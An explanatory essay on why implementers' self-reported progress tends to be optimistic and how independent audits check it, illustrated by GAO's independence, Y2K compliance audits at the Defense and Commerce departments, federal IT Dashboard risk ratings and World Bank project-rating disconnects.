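# Independent verification and self-reporting of progress in safety programmes

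## What progress reports, audits and independence mean

A safety programme is organised work to reduce a danger, such as replacing faulty aircraft parts, cutting factory smoke or keeping a computer system from causing harm. The organisation or team that carries out the work is the implementer. People usually learn how far the work has got from a self-report, which is an account of progress or risk that the implementer writes. Boards, legislatures, funders and the public rely heavily on these accounts because few of them can inspect the work themselves.

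Some programmes also have an assessor, a person or body that judges whether the implementer's claims are true or its work adequate. These two judgements can differ, because a hospital may truthfully report that it has fitted 90 fire doors and still have fitted the wrong kind. Verification means checking whether a particular claim is true. An audit is a systematic examination by an independent assessor, who applies stated criteria and reports a conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinction in its proposal for outside scrutiny of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A desk review is an assessment that rests mainly on documents the implementer supplies. It costs little and can catch contradictions in the documents, but it cannot detect a door that was recorded and never fitted.

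### How an honest report can mislead

Suppose a hospital has a list of 100 defective fire doors and reports that 90 repairs are complete. That number can be wrong even if nobody lied, because "complete" might mean that a contractor has sent an invoice, that a new door has been hung, or that someone has tested that the door closes. The loosest definition gives the highest count, but a reader who sees only the count will probably assume the strictest.

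A report can also mislead through selection, even if every sentence in it is accurate. The estates department may describe the two wards where every door passed its test and leave out the basement, where testing went badly. Optimism can inflate the figures too. A supervisor who expects to finish four doors by Friday may count them as finished on Wednesday, when the report is due. Small errors like this add up if they are all in the same direction. If three layers of management each round the figure up by 5%, the board will be told that about 90 doors are finished when the true number is 78.

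Rewards for good news bias self-reported progress in the programme's favour. A manager whose budget or promotion depends on steady progress has reason to count doubtful cases as successes, and staff learn which messages their superiors welcome. Brundage and colleagues describe a version of this in AI companies, where safety teams can be pressured to narrow their work or sign off early so that a product ships on time. They also point to groupthink, in which members of a close team keep their doubts to themselves and explain warnings away together. These mechanisms are plausible, but many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that carry out outside assessments of AI, so they have an interest in concluding that companies need outside assessors.

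Self-reports nonetheless have some advantages over outside audits. They are cheap, and an implementer can produce one every week, whereas an audit may take months and soon be out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit of an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes. The implementer also knows things that no visitor would think to ask about, such as which contractor cuts corners and which door the night staff prop open. An outsider free of conflicts of interest often lacks the access to learn any of this. For that reason, most audits begin with the self-report, which gives the auditor a list of claims to test.

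### What makes an audit office independent

National audit offices have had longer than most assessors to work out what independence requires. In 2007, members of their worldwide association, the International Organisation of Supreme Audit Institutions (INTOSAI), endorsed eight principles. These now circulate as INTOSAI's *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* (2019), where SAI stands for supreme audit institution. The four most relevant here are security of tenure, control of the office's own budget, a right to records and a right to publish. The declaration presents its detailed provisions as an ideal, and its preamble acknowledges that no audit office meets all of them. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies on behalf of Congress, comes close to this ideal on several points and falls short on others.

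INTOSAI recommends that the head of an audit office serve a long, fixed term and be appointed and removed through a process independent of the executive. Under U.S. federal law, the president appoints GAO's head, the comptroller general, with the Senate's consent, for a 15-year term. The law forbids reappointment, so nobody can offer a second term as a reward. Congress can remove the comptroller general only by impeachment or by joint resolution, and a resolution requires a cause such as permanent disability, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

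Inspectors general, who investigate wrongdoing in executive agencies, have proved easier to remove than the comptroller general, who heads GAO. President Donald Trump fired or demoted at least 20 of them between January and November 2025, according to Colorado Politics' *Senate and Trump on a collision course* (2025). Over the same months, GAO repeatedly found that agencies had unlawfully failed to spend money Congress had appropriated, but the comptroller general, Gene Dodaro, stayed in office until his term ended that December.

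Tenure protects GAO's sitting head but does little to protect the choice of the next one. In late 2026 Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a deputy director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), to lead GAO. WFTV's *Trump's pick to lead watchdog says he's no 'stooge'* reports that GAO had repeatedly found OMB's spending freezes unlawful over the previous two years. By statute, a commission of ten congressional leaders recommends at least three candidates to the president, but its usual lengthy review did not take place. Two former comptrollers general said the commission's role was a matter of law. Senator James Lankford, a Republican who supports Ueland, thought the White House had followed the letter of the law but was less sure it had followed the spirit. The statute leaves room for that reading because it obliges the commission to recommend names but does not explicitly confine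 the president to them. Ueland told senators he would act in a nonpartisan way. FedScoop's *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland’s nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote* reports that a committee sent his name to the full Senate by 8 votes to 7, over the objections of 540 former GAO employees. They wrote that if one party regards GAO's leadership as partisan, "even the strongest evidence becomes easy to dismiss". This could happen even if Ueland did nothing improper, since an audit is useful only to readers who believe it.

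Funding raises a similar problem. INTOSAI's *Lima Declaration*, the 1977 text that the Mexico principles build on, calls for audit offices to have a separate budget heading and to spend the money as they see fit. The executive should not control their funding. GAO belongs to the legislative branch and gets its budget of more than $900 million from Congress. An older text of the Budget and Accounting Act on GAO's website required the president to pass on the legislative branch's spending estimates without revision. The agencies that GAO audits therefore do not set its budget, although Congress could still underfund it.

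The U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records* requires agencies to give the comptroller general the information the office needs. If an agency delays, the comptroller general can make a written request, which the agency's head has 20 days to answer. After that, the comptroller general can report the refusal to the president and Congress, among others, and can sue 20 days after the report. A court can punish continued refusal as contempt.

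GAO's legal right to records has exceptions for foreign intelligence and for records that other statutes protect. The president or the director of OMB can also block a lawsuit by certifying that the record falls within certain exemptions from public disclosure and that releasing it could substantially impair the government's operations. The director of OMB can therefore block some of GAO's access to records, even though GAO audits OMB. FedScoop's *Ueland says he wouldn’t be a White House ‘lackey’* reports that Senator Gary Peters, a Democrat, accused OMB at Ueland's hearing of refusing to cooperate with GAO audits. The article adds that refusal had become a common tactic among agencies in the administration. Ueland disputed the senator's account of his position. Using a legal right to records can apparently take a good deal of time and political will.

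GAO's position is stronger on publication. INTOSAI holds that audit offices should decide the content and timing of their reports, and should be free to publish them once delivered to the proper authority. GAO may show an agency a draft and invite comments. Under the U.S. Code's *Availability of draft reports*, the agency cannot delay the report by not commenting, and if its comments lead GAO to change a finding significantly, the final report must state the change and the reason for it.

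GAO cannot make anyone act. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) the U.S. Supreme Court held that the comptroller general may not exercise executive powers, because Congress can remove the holder of that office. This arrangement shields GAO from the president, but it also keeps GAO from giving orders to the president's agencies. Russell Vought, the director of OMB, has told agency heads to treat GAO's reports and legal opinions as non-binding. GAO can apply pressure only through publicity. A 2022 law, set out in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Comptroller General reports*, requires it to publish how long its suggestions to Congress have gone without action, and any known costs of agencies not carrying out its priority recommendations.

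### Who is assessing, and how sure they are

Auditors classify assessments by the assessor's relation to the implementer. In a first-party assessment, the organisation examines itself, as when the hospital's estates department inspects the doors. A second-party assessment is done by someone with a direct stake in the work, such as a customer checking a supplier or a ministry checking the hospital whose doors it paid for. A third-party assessor is outside the organisation and has no direct stake in the work. These labels are only a rough guide to independence. An audit firm that the hospital hires and pays counts as a third party even if the hospital can replace it next year. An internal audit unit may be frank and well informed, even though the Lima Declaration describes such units as necessarily subordinate to the head of their department.

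Auditors also state how much confidence their conclusions deserve. Reasonable assurance means high confidence, but not certainty. The auditor tests, inspects and seeks outside confirmation until the remaining risk of an important error is low, and then gives a positive opinion, for example that the report is fairly stated in all material respects. For limited assurance the auditor does less, mainly asking questions and looking for inconsistent figures. The conclusion is worded negatively, as a statement that nothing came to the auditor's attention to suggest that the report is wrong. An auditor who read the hospital's invoices and interviewed its managers might honestly write that statement without opening any of the doors. Brundage and colleagues propose their own four-level assurance scale for AI companies.

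The word "independent" is too imprecise on its own, because an assessor can be independent in some respects but not others. Independence can be divided into six questions, called the conditions of separation.

1. Who appoints the assessor? An implementer that chooses its own can choose a gentle one and drop a strict one.
2. Who pays it? An assessor whose income depends on the implementer's goodwill has a reason to keep the implementer content.
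3. What can it see? Access may stop at published documents or extend to raw records, staff and the site itself, and no conclusion can be firmer than the evidence beneath it.
4. Who sets the criteria? Whoever defines "complete" settles much of the result before anyone inspects anything.
5. Who controls publication? An implementer may have the right to delay a report, to veto it or to demand redaction, the removal of confidential material before a report comes out.
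6. Who must act on the findings? If nobody has a duty to respond, an accurate report can sit on a shelf while the danger remains.

An assessor could score well on all six and still not be competent. In fact, the people furthest from a programme usually understand it least.

### Ninety doors and a sample of twenty

The Lima Declaration notes that an audit can rarely cover everything, so auditors usually have to sample. Suppose an auditor picks 20 of the hospital's 90 "complete" doors at random, tests them and finds that 14 are complete. The best single estimate is that 14/20, or 70%, of the 90 doors are complete, which is about 63.

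Another random draw could easily have turned up 12 good doors or 16, so the auditor should also give a range. One standard method is the Wilson interval. For a share *p* in a sample of *n*, its two ends are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *p* = 0.7 and *n* = 20, the centre is 0.668 and the half-width 0.187. The interval runs from about 48% to 85%, or from 43 to 77 doors. (The formula treats the 90 doors as a very large pool; a correction for so small a group would narrow the range somewhat.) The precise number of finished doors stays uncertain, but the hospital's claim does not survive. Six doors failed, so at most 84 can be complete, and that bound needs no statistics at all.

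Even if all 20 doors had passed, the lower end of the interval would have been about 84%, so some 14 of the 90 doors could still have been unfinished. This also assumes that the auditor chose the sample. If the hospital had chosen it, all 20 doors could have come from its 63 good ones. The count also gives every door equal weight. If a single faulty door protects the intensive care unit, a random sample of 20 has only a 22% chance of including it.

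The audit's result depends as much on how the auditor defines completion as on the arithmetic. If the auditor had accepted an invoice as proof of completion, all 20 doors might have passed. The sample also cannot show whether the hospital chose the right repair, since a door can meet its specification and still burn through too quickly.

The hardest limit to overcome is the list itself. The auditor chose from 90 doors that the hospital had already identified, so a defective door that the original survey missed could not be selected. Inspecting all 100 would not have found it either. To find it, someone has to examine the building itself by walking the corridors, reading the incident log and asking the night staff what worries them. An auditor whose contract covers only "the 90 completed repairs" does not have the site access or the freedom to look beyond the implementer's list that this requires.

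## Year 2000 repairs: agency reports and the audit offices' checks

For decades programmers saved storage space by recording only the last two digits of a year, so that 98 meant 1998. GAO explained in testimony to Congress that this made 2000 indistinguishable from 1900, because both became 00. Suppose a payroll program calculated the age of a clerk born in 1960 by subtracting her year of birth from the current year. In 1998 it would get 98 − 60 = 38, but in 2000 it would get 00 − 60 = −60. The program might then stop, reject her record, or continue and pay the wrong amount. A programmer could usually correct one such line in minutes. Finding all of them was much harder, because a two-digit year could be in old, undocumented code, in a microchip, or in a file from another organisation.

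US federal agencies worked on this "Year 2000" or "Y2K" problem from about 1996 to the end of 1999. GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, divided the work into five phases in a guide for agencies, *Year 2000 Computing Crisis*. In the awareness phase, managers learned of the problem and organised a response. In the assessment phase, an agency listed its systems and ranked them by how badly each one's failure would affect its core services. Renovation meant repairing, replacing or retiring the faulty systems, validation meant testing them, and implementation meant putting them into use.

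In May 1997 OMB ordered agencies to report every quarter on their "mission-critical" systems, those their main work depended on. Each agency had to state how many were compliant and how many it was repairing, replacing or retiring. According to *Year 2000 Fix on Schedule* (Ferris, 1997), no agency reported being behind schedule in the first round, and agencies counted 21% of their 7,649 mission-critical systems as ready. They expected to spend $2.8 billion, but by the end of 1998 the estimate had risen to $6.4 billion.

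A compliant system was one that could process dates correctly across the change of century. The definition didn't specify how to check this, so a manager could report a system as compliant on the basis of a programmer's opinion, a letter from the manufacturer or a full test with the clock set forward. OMB also let agencies decide which systems were mission-critical, because agencies knew their own systems best. Agencies therefore drew up the list of systems and, in practice, also chose the standard for crossing a system off it. Some agencies revised their early figures after applying a stricter definition. GAO later asked for common expectations about what each phase should include. When it closed that recommendation, GAO recorded that OMB had told agencies in April 1998 to report in line with GAO's guide.

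### The Defense Department's 430 compliant systems

The Defense Department had more at stake than any other agency, with well over a third of the government's mission-critical systems. In November 1997 it reported that 430 of its mission-critical systems were compliant. Its inspector general checked that claim and reported in June 1998 that the department's branches and agencies had certified only 109 of the 430, or 25.3%. Lieberman (1999), the office's head of auditing, summarised the result for Congress in *The Year 2000 Technology Challenge at the Department of Defense*.

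The auditors checked whether managers had met the department's certification requirements before reporting a system as compliant. They found that some managers had certified systems without testing or inspecting them, and that others had relied on another organisation's word. Nextgov's *DOD reports more systems need Y2K fix* (1998) reports that the auditors drew a sample from the 430. The 109 was therefore probably projected from that sample, although Lieberman's summary presents it as a count, with no margin of error.

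Press accounts described the finding somewhat more broadly than Lieberman did. Nextgov reported that only a quarter of the systems "were actually Year 2000-compliant", and Route Fifty's *IG* (1999) reported that managers had tested only a quarter before certifying them. The audit shows that the department had no sound basis for telling OMB that 321 systems were ready. It does not show that those systems were faulty, because a system without a certificate might still have handled dates correctly.

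People inside the department gave two explanations. Lieberman told Nextgov that officials had not known that "compliant" meant tested, and that they had treated the figures as a "reporting drill" whose numbers nobody would care about. There is good support for this. An official at a Defense weapons agency wrote to the inspector general that the first version of the department's Year 2000 plan had not required testing, and that managers could certify their own systems with a checklist. A Navy combat control system shows how that worked in practice. The Naval Sea Systems Command certified it in October 1997 under criteria that the department later replaced, and testing of the whole system was still incomplete when it appeared in the department's database as compliant, as the DoD Inspector General found. (DoD stands for Department of Defense.)

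Bill Curtis, who led the department's Year 2000 work, gave the other explanation. He told Nextgov that pressure from the top had made people afraid to report any completion date later than December 1998, "because we 'shot' the messengers". His account is fairly credible because he had little to gain by admitting this. It also fits with the first explanation, since a vague definition gave managers room to choose their answer and they knew which one their superiors wanted.

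At the end of April 1998, about five weeks before the inspector general's audit came out, GAO warned that the department lacked complete and reliable information on its systems. Nextgov's *GAO report hits DOD Y2K efforts* (1998) reports GAO's view that some mission-critical systems were "almost certain" to fail unless the department took corrective action.

The inspector general was only partly independent. The president appoints the inspector general, but the office belongs to the department it audits. The criteria came from the department's own Year 2000 plan. The audits grew out of what Lieberman called an informal partnership with the department's chief information officer (CIO), the official responsible for its computer systems and its Year 2000 reporting. This closeness let auditors work on site, and managers often corrected problems before a report came out. It could also have made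 the auditors lenient, but they still published a figure that embarrassed the department. An outsider without access to the certification records probably could not have produced that figure.

### What the department changed

The department agreed with the inspector general's recommendations. It required independent tests and contingency plans for every mission-critical system, rewrote its guidance on certification, and began building a database to track each system through the phases. Curtis said the audit had "caused such a stink" that the department began to require two certifications instead of one. Agencies within the department would also report monthly instead of quarterly, according to DVIDS, a military news service. Route Fifty's *Beat the Clock* (1998) reports that the inspector general wanted independent verification of each system's readiness. In August 1998 Defense Secretary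 William Cohen declared progress insufficient and made senior commanders, as well as computer staff, accountable for the repairs.

That month's quarterly report was worse in some respects than the one before it. In May the department had expected 34 mission-critical systems to miss OMB's deadline of March 1999, and now it expected 69. The number of systems at least two months behind schedule had risen from 9 to 51. Officials attributed part of the increase to new "candor and openness" in reporting. If they were right, the figures worsened partly because reporting had become more accurate, and a reader who saw only the quarterly figures could have mistaken this for a decline in the programme.

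Representative Steve Horn, who chaired a House subcommittee on government management, also put pressure on agencies by issuing report cards that graded each one. He gave the government a D overall in both August and December 1998. Route Fifty's *As SBA finishes date code work, OMB lauds federal 2000 progress* (1998) quotes an OMB official who was pleased that the grade point average was improving, although agencies had not finished testing nearly 40% of their systems. The public can easily understand a grade but cannot tell from it whether an agency has listed an untested system as compliant.

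Outsiders disagreed about how far to trust the new figures. John Koskinen, who chaired the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, told Nextgov in August 1998 that he had confidence in the department's count and saw no attempt to mislead. Olga Grkavac of the Information Technology Association of America, a trade group, replied that there was "just no way to verify the numbers". The DoD inspector general returned to the question in *Guidance for the DoD Year 2000 Quarterly Report* (1999), which found that the department had left at least 21 mission-critical systems out of its November 1998 report, along with the inspector general's own submission, which had arrived on time. In the February 1999 report, the auditors found 40 discrepancies, 36 of them errors that headquarters staff had made while compiling figures by hand. They concluded that the errors were too few and too small to distort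 the overall picture.

This conclusion is less reassuring than it seems, because this part of the audit was a desk review. The auditors compared the department's consolidated report with the reports its agencies had submitted. That could reveal numbers copied incorrectly, but not whether an agency had called an untested system compliant, which was the problem the 1998 audit had found.

### A shorter list and an easier one

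The reported share of compliant systems across the government rose from 50% in OMB's August 1998 report to 79% in February 1999 and 93% in OMB's next report. At the Defense Department, the share rose both because more systems were finished and because unfinished ones were taken off the list. The table uses Lieberman's counts of compliant systems and the department's totals for mission-critical systems. The August total comes from Nextgov, and the later totals come from the inspector general's reports, including the DoD Inspector General's *Summary of DoD Year 2000 Audit and Inspection Reports II* (1999). The last column shows what the share would have been if the total had stayed at its August level.

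| Report | Compliant systems | Systems on the list | Share of the current list | Share of the August list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1998 | 1,236 | 2,965 | 42% | 42% |
| November 1998 | 1,352 | 2,642 | 51% | 46% |
| February 1999 | 1,670 | 2,306 | 72% | 56% |

In six months the share rose by about 31 percentage points, and roughly half of that came from the shorter list. The department may have had legitimate reasons to shorten it, such as retiring old systems or removing ones that had never been critical. If some of the removed systems were already compliant, repair teams finished more systems than the net gain of 434. But a member of Congress who saw only the percentages would probably have thought repairs were going much faster than they were.

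In November 1998 the Commerce Department reported that 367 of its 458 critical systems, or 80%, were compliant. Its inspector general examined 14 systems in seven bureaus, all from an earlier list of critical systems that the bureaus had reported as compliant. The inspectors interviewed staff and asked for test plans, test cases and results. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Department Is Working to Improve Accuracy of Reporting Y2K Compliance Status* (1999) reports that the inspectors could not confirm compliance for three of the 14, mainly because nobody had tested them thoroughly with dates after 1999. They found very little evidence of adequate testing for eight of the 14.

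The inspectors were more troubled by which systems the bureaus had counted. Five of the 14 were not critical, and one system listed as critical had not been run since 1995. Some systems for the 2000 census, which were clearly critical, were missing from the list. Of the 11 systems that were compliant, ten had needed little or no repair, because their programmers had already allowed for the new century or because the systems hardly used dates. One repair was to widen a single year field on a printed report. Only three of the 14 systems were both critical and heavily dependent on dates. One of those three was not compliant, and only one had test documents to support the claim that it was compliant.

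The inspectors had chosen the systems by judgement, so these fractions may not hold for the other systems on the department's list. They had also been looking for important systems, and later in the review for ones with serious date problems, which makes it more striking that they found so few. Their report explains that in most bureaus the technical staff who had worked on a system designated it compliant, and that until recently the department had not checked what the bureaus sent in. Commerce's new CIO had himself written in October 1998 that the count might be "too optimistic". He agreed to hire a contractor to validate 40 of the most important systems and to have the heads of bureaus sign their monthly reports.

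### What a quiet New Year proves

On 1 January 2000 computers around the world kept working, with few serious failures. Some people concluded that the repairs had succeeded, and others that the danger had always been small. The outcome is weak evidence for either view, because there would have been few serious failures in both cases.

Agencies found real faults in important systems, which supports the view that the repairs succeeded. Programmers at the Commerce Department had to renovate 75% of the modules in a system that controlled export licences. Auditors at the Defense Department found 131 telephone switches at military bases that the department would not replace or correct by OMB's deadline. By early 1999, auditors had also begun to report progress. Lieberman testified that recent audits were generally much more positive than the previous year's, and his office reported that military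 health officials had completed independent verification of all 13 of their mission-critical systems.

The same audits can also support the view that the danger was exaggerated. If most of the compliant systems that the Commerce inspectors examined needed little or no repair, then a count of "mission-critical systems" greatly overstated how many were likely to fail. The inspectors could not confirm that three systems were compliant, but they judged the risk of failure low for two of them, which rarely used the year. Sceptics also point to countries and small businesses that did little to prepare and had little trouble. That comparison is useful, but many of these countries and businesses relied less on computers or had bought software that its makers had already corrected.

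Records of the faults testers found, and of what each would have done if left unrepaired, would better distinguish the two readings. In March 1999 Lieberman told Congress that he expected the large tests planned for that year to find many undetected glitches, and that people might reasonably doubt the tests if they did not. The audit evidence suggests that a minority of systems had serious faults that needed repair, while a much larger number without such faults made the programme look both more alarming and more successful than it was.

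Whichever reading is right, the quiet New Year does not show that the Defense Department's claim of November 1997 was accurate. Repair teams had two more years to work, much of it under stricter rules prompted by the inspector general's audit, so a system wrongly reported as compliant in 1997 could have been fixed before the date changed.

### Risk ratings on the federal IT Dashboard

Federal agencies still report on their own computer projects. OMB runs a public website, the IT Dashboard, where each agency's CIO rates the risk of the agency's major information technology investments, with green meaning low risk. The ratings help officials and Congress decide which projects need attention. The government was spending more than $80 billion a year on information technology when GAO examined the ratings in *IT Dashboard* (2016).

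GAO assessed the risk of 95 investments itself and compared each assessment with the CIO's rating. Nextgov's *Are CIOs being frank with the IT dashboard?* (2016) reports that GAO saw more risk than the CIO did in 65% of them. GAO also compared the agencies' rating methods with OMB's guidance, which suggested six factors, including risk management and a project's past performance. According to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*, all 17 agencies used at least two of these factors and nine used all six, but they interpreted them differently. Most agencies considered active risks such as funding cuts or staffing changes. Others checked only whether a project had followed the agency's procedures for managing risk, so a project that was losing its engineers could still score well if it had followed them.

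ExecutiveGov's *GAO Reviews Quality, Frequency of CIO Ratings on Federal IT Dashboard* adds that agencies had not updated 40 of the ratings at the time of the audit, and that seven agencies left active risks out of their ratings. Both faults help to explain why the CIOs' ratings tended to be optimistic. Leaving out a risk can only make a project look safer, and an old rating, though it could err in either direction, misses any problems that have appeared since.

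GAO's ratings deserve some caution too. An auditor at the Defense Department could check whether a certificate existed, but a risk rating is a forecast that two competent people may disagree about. GAO may also lean towards pessimism, since auditors seldom get blamed for warnings that don't come true. The fairest test would be to follow the 95 investments for several years and see whose ratings better predicted the delays, overruns and cancellations.

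GAO made 25 recommendations to 15 agencies. Twelve agencies generally agreed or made no comment, and three disagreed. GAO's *Improving the Management of IT Acquisitions and Operations* records that by December 2018, two and a half years later, agencies had fully carried out 14 of the 25.

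## World Bank projects: managers' ratings and the independent evaluator's

The World Bank, which lends to governments for projects such as roads, schools and water systems, has produced thousands of paired ratings, compared with the 95 pairs GAO had when it checked the IT Dashboard. Bank staff rate each project when it closes. The Independent Evaluation Group (IEG), which is part of the Bank but reports to its executive board, then rates every project by the same criteria. *IEG Annual Report 2025* lists 307 completed reviews in fiscal year 2025, and IEG's analysis the previous year covered 2,982 operations. Most of these projects are not safety programmes, but the Bank has the same difficulty as the Defense Department had, since the people who run a project also report on how well it went.

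### How the Bank and IEG rate a project

When a project closes, the Bank's team writes a completion report and rates the outcome on a six-point scale. The top three ratings are highly satisfactory, satisfactory and moderately satisfactory, and the bottom three are their unsatisfactory counterparts. The rating depends on whether the objectives were relevant, how far the project achieved them and how efficiently it used its money. The Bank and its Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) judge each project against its own objectives, which allows for the fact that building schools is harder in a country at war than in a peaceful one. But a team can also improve its chances of a good rating by choosing modest objectives.

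The Independent Evaluation Group (IEG, 2024) describes its part of the procedure in a manual for reviewers. A reviewer reads the completion report, the loan agreement, the original project plan and the Bank's strategy for the country, and is not expected to look for evidence beyond these documents. The reviewer then interviews the last person to lead the project team, without revealing the draft review or the proposed ratings. A senior evaluator checks the draft against the same documents, and an IEG manager or coordinator checks it again. The Bank's director for the region then has two weeks to comment and may invite the borrower to comment too. IEG can change its ratings in response before publishing the finished review.

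These checks probably make the ratings more consistent, but nobody involved in them visits the project. So although IEG is fairly independent in whom it answers to and what it publishes, it is much less independent in the evidence it can see. IEG acknowledges this in its manual by calling the review a validation of the Bank's self-evaluation rather than an independent evaluation of the project.

For some projects the Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) also carries out a full evaluation, called a Project Performance Assessment Report. Its ratings replace those of the desk review in IEG's public dataset, *World Bank Project Ratings*. Comparing the two sets of ratings would show how often the full evaluation changed the result. This would be a fair test of the desk reviews only if IEG had picked the projects at random. If IEG had picked projects it already doubted, the desk reviews would look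 worse than they are.

### How often the ratings differ

The Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) calls a difference between the project team's outcome rating and its own a "disconnect". Its *Results and Performance of the World Bank Group 2021* gives a disconnect rate of 18% for projects that closed in fiscal year 2019 and 15% for those that closed in 2020. These rates don't show how far apart the ratings were on the scale.

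The team and the reviewer apply the same criteria to mostly the same evidence, so a mistake in the completion report can affect both ratings. Their agreement on about 85% of projects therefore does not mean that 85% of the self-ratings were right.

A downgrade doesn't prove that a project failed, either. *Behind the Mirror* (2016), IEG's evaluation of the Bank's self-evaluation systems, reported that inadequate evidence of results was a factor in 70% of all downgrades. Some of these projects may have been sound but unproven, like the Defense Department's uncertified computer systems.

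The Bank's managers also tracked the disconnect rate and put pressure on teams over it. A team that fears a downgrade can rate itself more honestly, collect better evidence, or learn what reviewers like to read. Any of these would lower the rate, so a falling rate is only weak evidence that teams have become more honest.

The gap between managers' ratings and those of the Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) grew for advisory projects at the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that invests in companies and advises them. IFC's managers acknowledged this in their reply to IEG's *Results and Performance of the World Bank Group 2017* (2018). IEG's ratings of those projects had been falling, and the gap would widen if results got worse and managers didn't lower their own ratings as much. IEG's reviews of IFC projects have also included field visits, which may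 reveal problems that a desk review would miss.

### Why ratings jumped in 2020

The share of Bank projects whose outcomes were rated satisfactory or better rose from 34% in fiscal year 2019 to 51% in 2020. The table shows this and other ratings from the Independent Evaluation Group's 2021 report. "Quality at entry" is how well the Bank prepared a project, and "monitoring" is short for monitoring and evaluation, which means collecting and using data on a project's results.

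| Measure | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Average outcome rating, from 1 to 6 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Outcome satisfactory or better | 34% | 51% |
| Outcome moderately satisfactory or better | 79% | 88% |
| Quality at entry moderately satisfactory or better | 76% | 81% |
| Monitoring quality substantial or high | 51% | 59% |
| Disconnect rate | 18% | 15% |

The 2020 figures covered 194 projects. The Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) had yet to review another 20, and the teams on a further 26 had not finished their reports. Teams tend to finish sooner when a project has gone well, so the early figures may have been too favourable. IEG's *Results and Performance of the World Bank Group 2024* puts the average for 2020 at 4.3, which suggests that most of the rise remained after the late reports came in.

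IEG tested several explanations for the jump. A change in the mix of projects did not explain it, because ratings rose within almost every category and in every region. The pandemic did not explain it either, because ratings were already higher for reports that arrived before it began. IEG also ran a regression that controlled for country capacity, loan size, changes to a project's objectives and the time IEG took to finish its review, but the effect of closing in 2020 remained large and mostly unexplained.

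IEG found no evidence that its reviewers had become more lenient, citing the stable disconnect rate. The figures partly support this, since a fall of three percentage points is about six projects out of 194. Even if stricter reviewers had moved all six below satisfactory, the share would still have been about 48%. However, the disconnect rate would not show whether teams and reviewers had become more generous together, or whether reviewers were accepting a more persuasive kind of report.

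The projects themselves may have improved. The Bank seems to have prepared them better, and IEG found no sign that it was avoiding risk to protect its ratings. Among education projects that followed an earlier one in the same country, 82% of those with many new elements did at least as well as their predecessors, compared with 64% of those with few. But teams added new elements mostly to projects that were already going well. The scores for preparation are also less informative than they look, because raters assign them when a project closes, and knowing that it succeeded can lead them to judge the original plan more favourably.

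Better reporting is another possible cause. The Bank reformed its completion reports in 2017, and IEG thought staff might have become more comfortable with the new method or learned to explain more clearly how a project led to its results. It could not measure either effect. It did measure the quality of monitoring, and suggested this could explain part of the jump. IEG cites an estimate by Raimondo that projects with good monitoring score between 0.13 and 0.40 points higher. The share of such projects rose by 8 percentage points, which would raise the average rating by at most 0.08 × 0.40, or about 0.03 points. That is perhaps a tenth of the actual rise of about 0.3 points.

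The timing fits a change in reporting better than a change in the projects. The projects that closed in 2020 had been designed at different times and for different countries, so it would be odd if they had all improved at once. A new way of writing reports could affect all of them in the same year, and would produce a single jump followed by a plateau. The average did stay at 4.3 through 2023. IEG attributes the plateau to growth in the share of projects in fragile or conflict-affected countries, where ratings are usually lower, from 31% to 37% over those years. Both explanations could be true.

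### What the evidence could support

In its 2021 report, IEG also examined how teams measured their results. It studied 707 objectives, in 268 projects, that involved strengthening institutions such as ministries or city governments. For 7% of them the team had defined no indicator. For 53% the team relied on anecdotes or measured only outputs, meaning whether it had carried out the planned activities. Another 28% had only indirect measures, such as shorter travel times for a project meant to strengthen a transport ministry. About a third had a direct or at least plausible measure. In Maputo, for example, residents scored the city's services on report cards.

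Projects with strong and weak evidence received similar ratings. On a four-point scale of how far a project had met its objective, those with direct measures averaged 2.7, those with indirect measures 2.8 and those with weak evidence 2.6. Only objectives without any indicator scored much lower, at 2.0. A team could therefore get nearly the same rating by counting training sessions as by checking whether the ministry worked better afterwards.

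Among the numerical targets recorded as fully achieved, teams reported hitting 27% of the original ones and 33% of the revised ones exactly. IEG called this implausible and questioned the data. The suspicion is reasonable for a target such as average travel time, but less so for one such as building 50 schools, because a contractor paid to build 50 will usually stop there. IEG also acknowledged that it and the Bank's managers seldom scrutinised whether targets were ambitious enough. The project team and the borrower therefore largely decide what counts as success, even though IEG assigns the final rating.

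These weaknesses show that ratings could rise without any improvement in results, but they don't explain the jump, because they also affected projects that closed years earlier. Better-written reports probably contributed more to the jump than better projects did, but the evidence is indirect. To settle the question, someone would need to visit a random sample of projects from both years and measure the results again.

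### Ratings and candour

For *Behind the Mirror*, the Independent Evaluation Group interviewed 110 managers and staff and held focus groups and workshops. It concluded that staff wrote self-evaluations with a "compliance mindset" that reduced candour and careful thought about why projects failed. Team leaders had little incentive to warn of problems early, and optimistic reporting made the ratings of projects still under way less accurate. Most staff did not consider the system a source of timely and credible information. The reports cost the World Bank Group millions of dollars a year, according to the Independent Evaluation Group's *Learning from Evaluation*, yet staff rarely used the lessons in them.

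Interviews are good evidence of how staff feel about ratings, but they can't show how much the ratings reduce candour. Staff said they valued voluntary studies, such as impact evaluations, more than the compulsory reports. That is consistent with IEG's conclusion, but teams usually choose such studies because they already want to learn something, so the studies may be useful for that reason rather than because they are unrated.

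IEG was also judging a system it had helped design, and its own ratings were a source of the pressure. It accepted some of the responsibility and quoted an outside panel that had called the system "broken". Its recommendations included letting teams change course more easily and rewarding good self-evaluation. It also wanted managers to focus less on ratings and disconnects.

The Bank was already planning to reform its completion reports. In 2018 its managers listed that reform among the steps they had taken to improve projects, along with new rules for changing a project partway through. IFC's managers said they were using their action plan on *Behind the Mirror* to address problems with knowledge and learning. These replies answer only part of the criticism, because IEG had blamed incentives more than templates, and a new template does not give a team leader a reason to admit failure.

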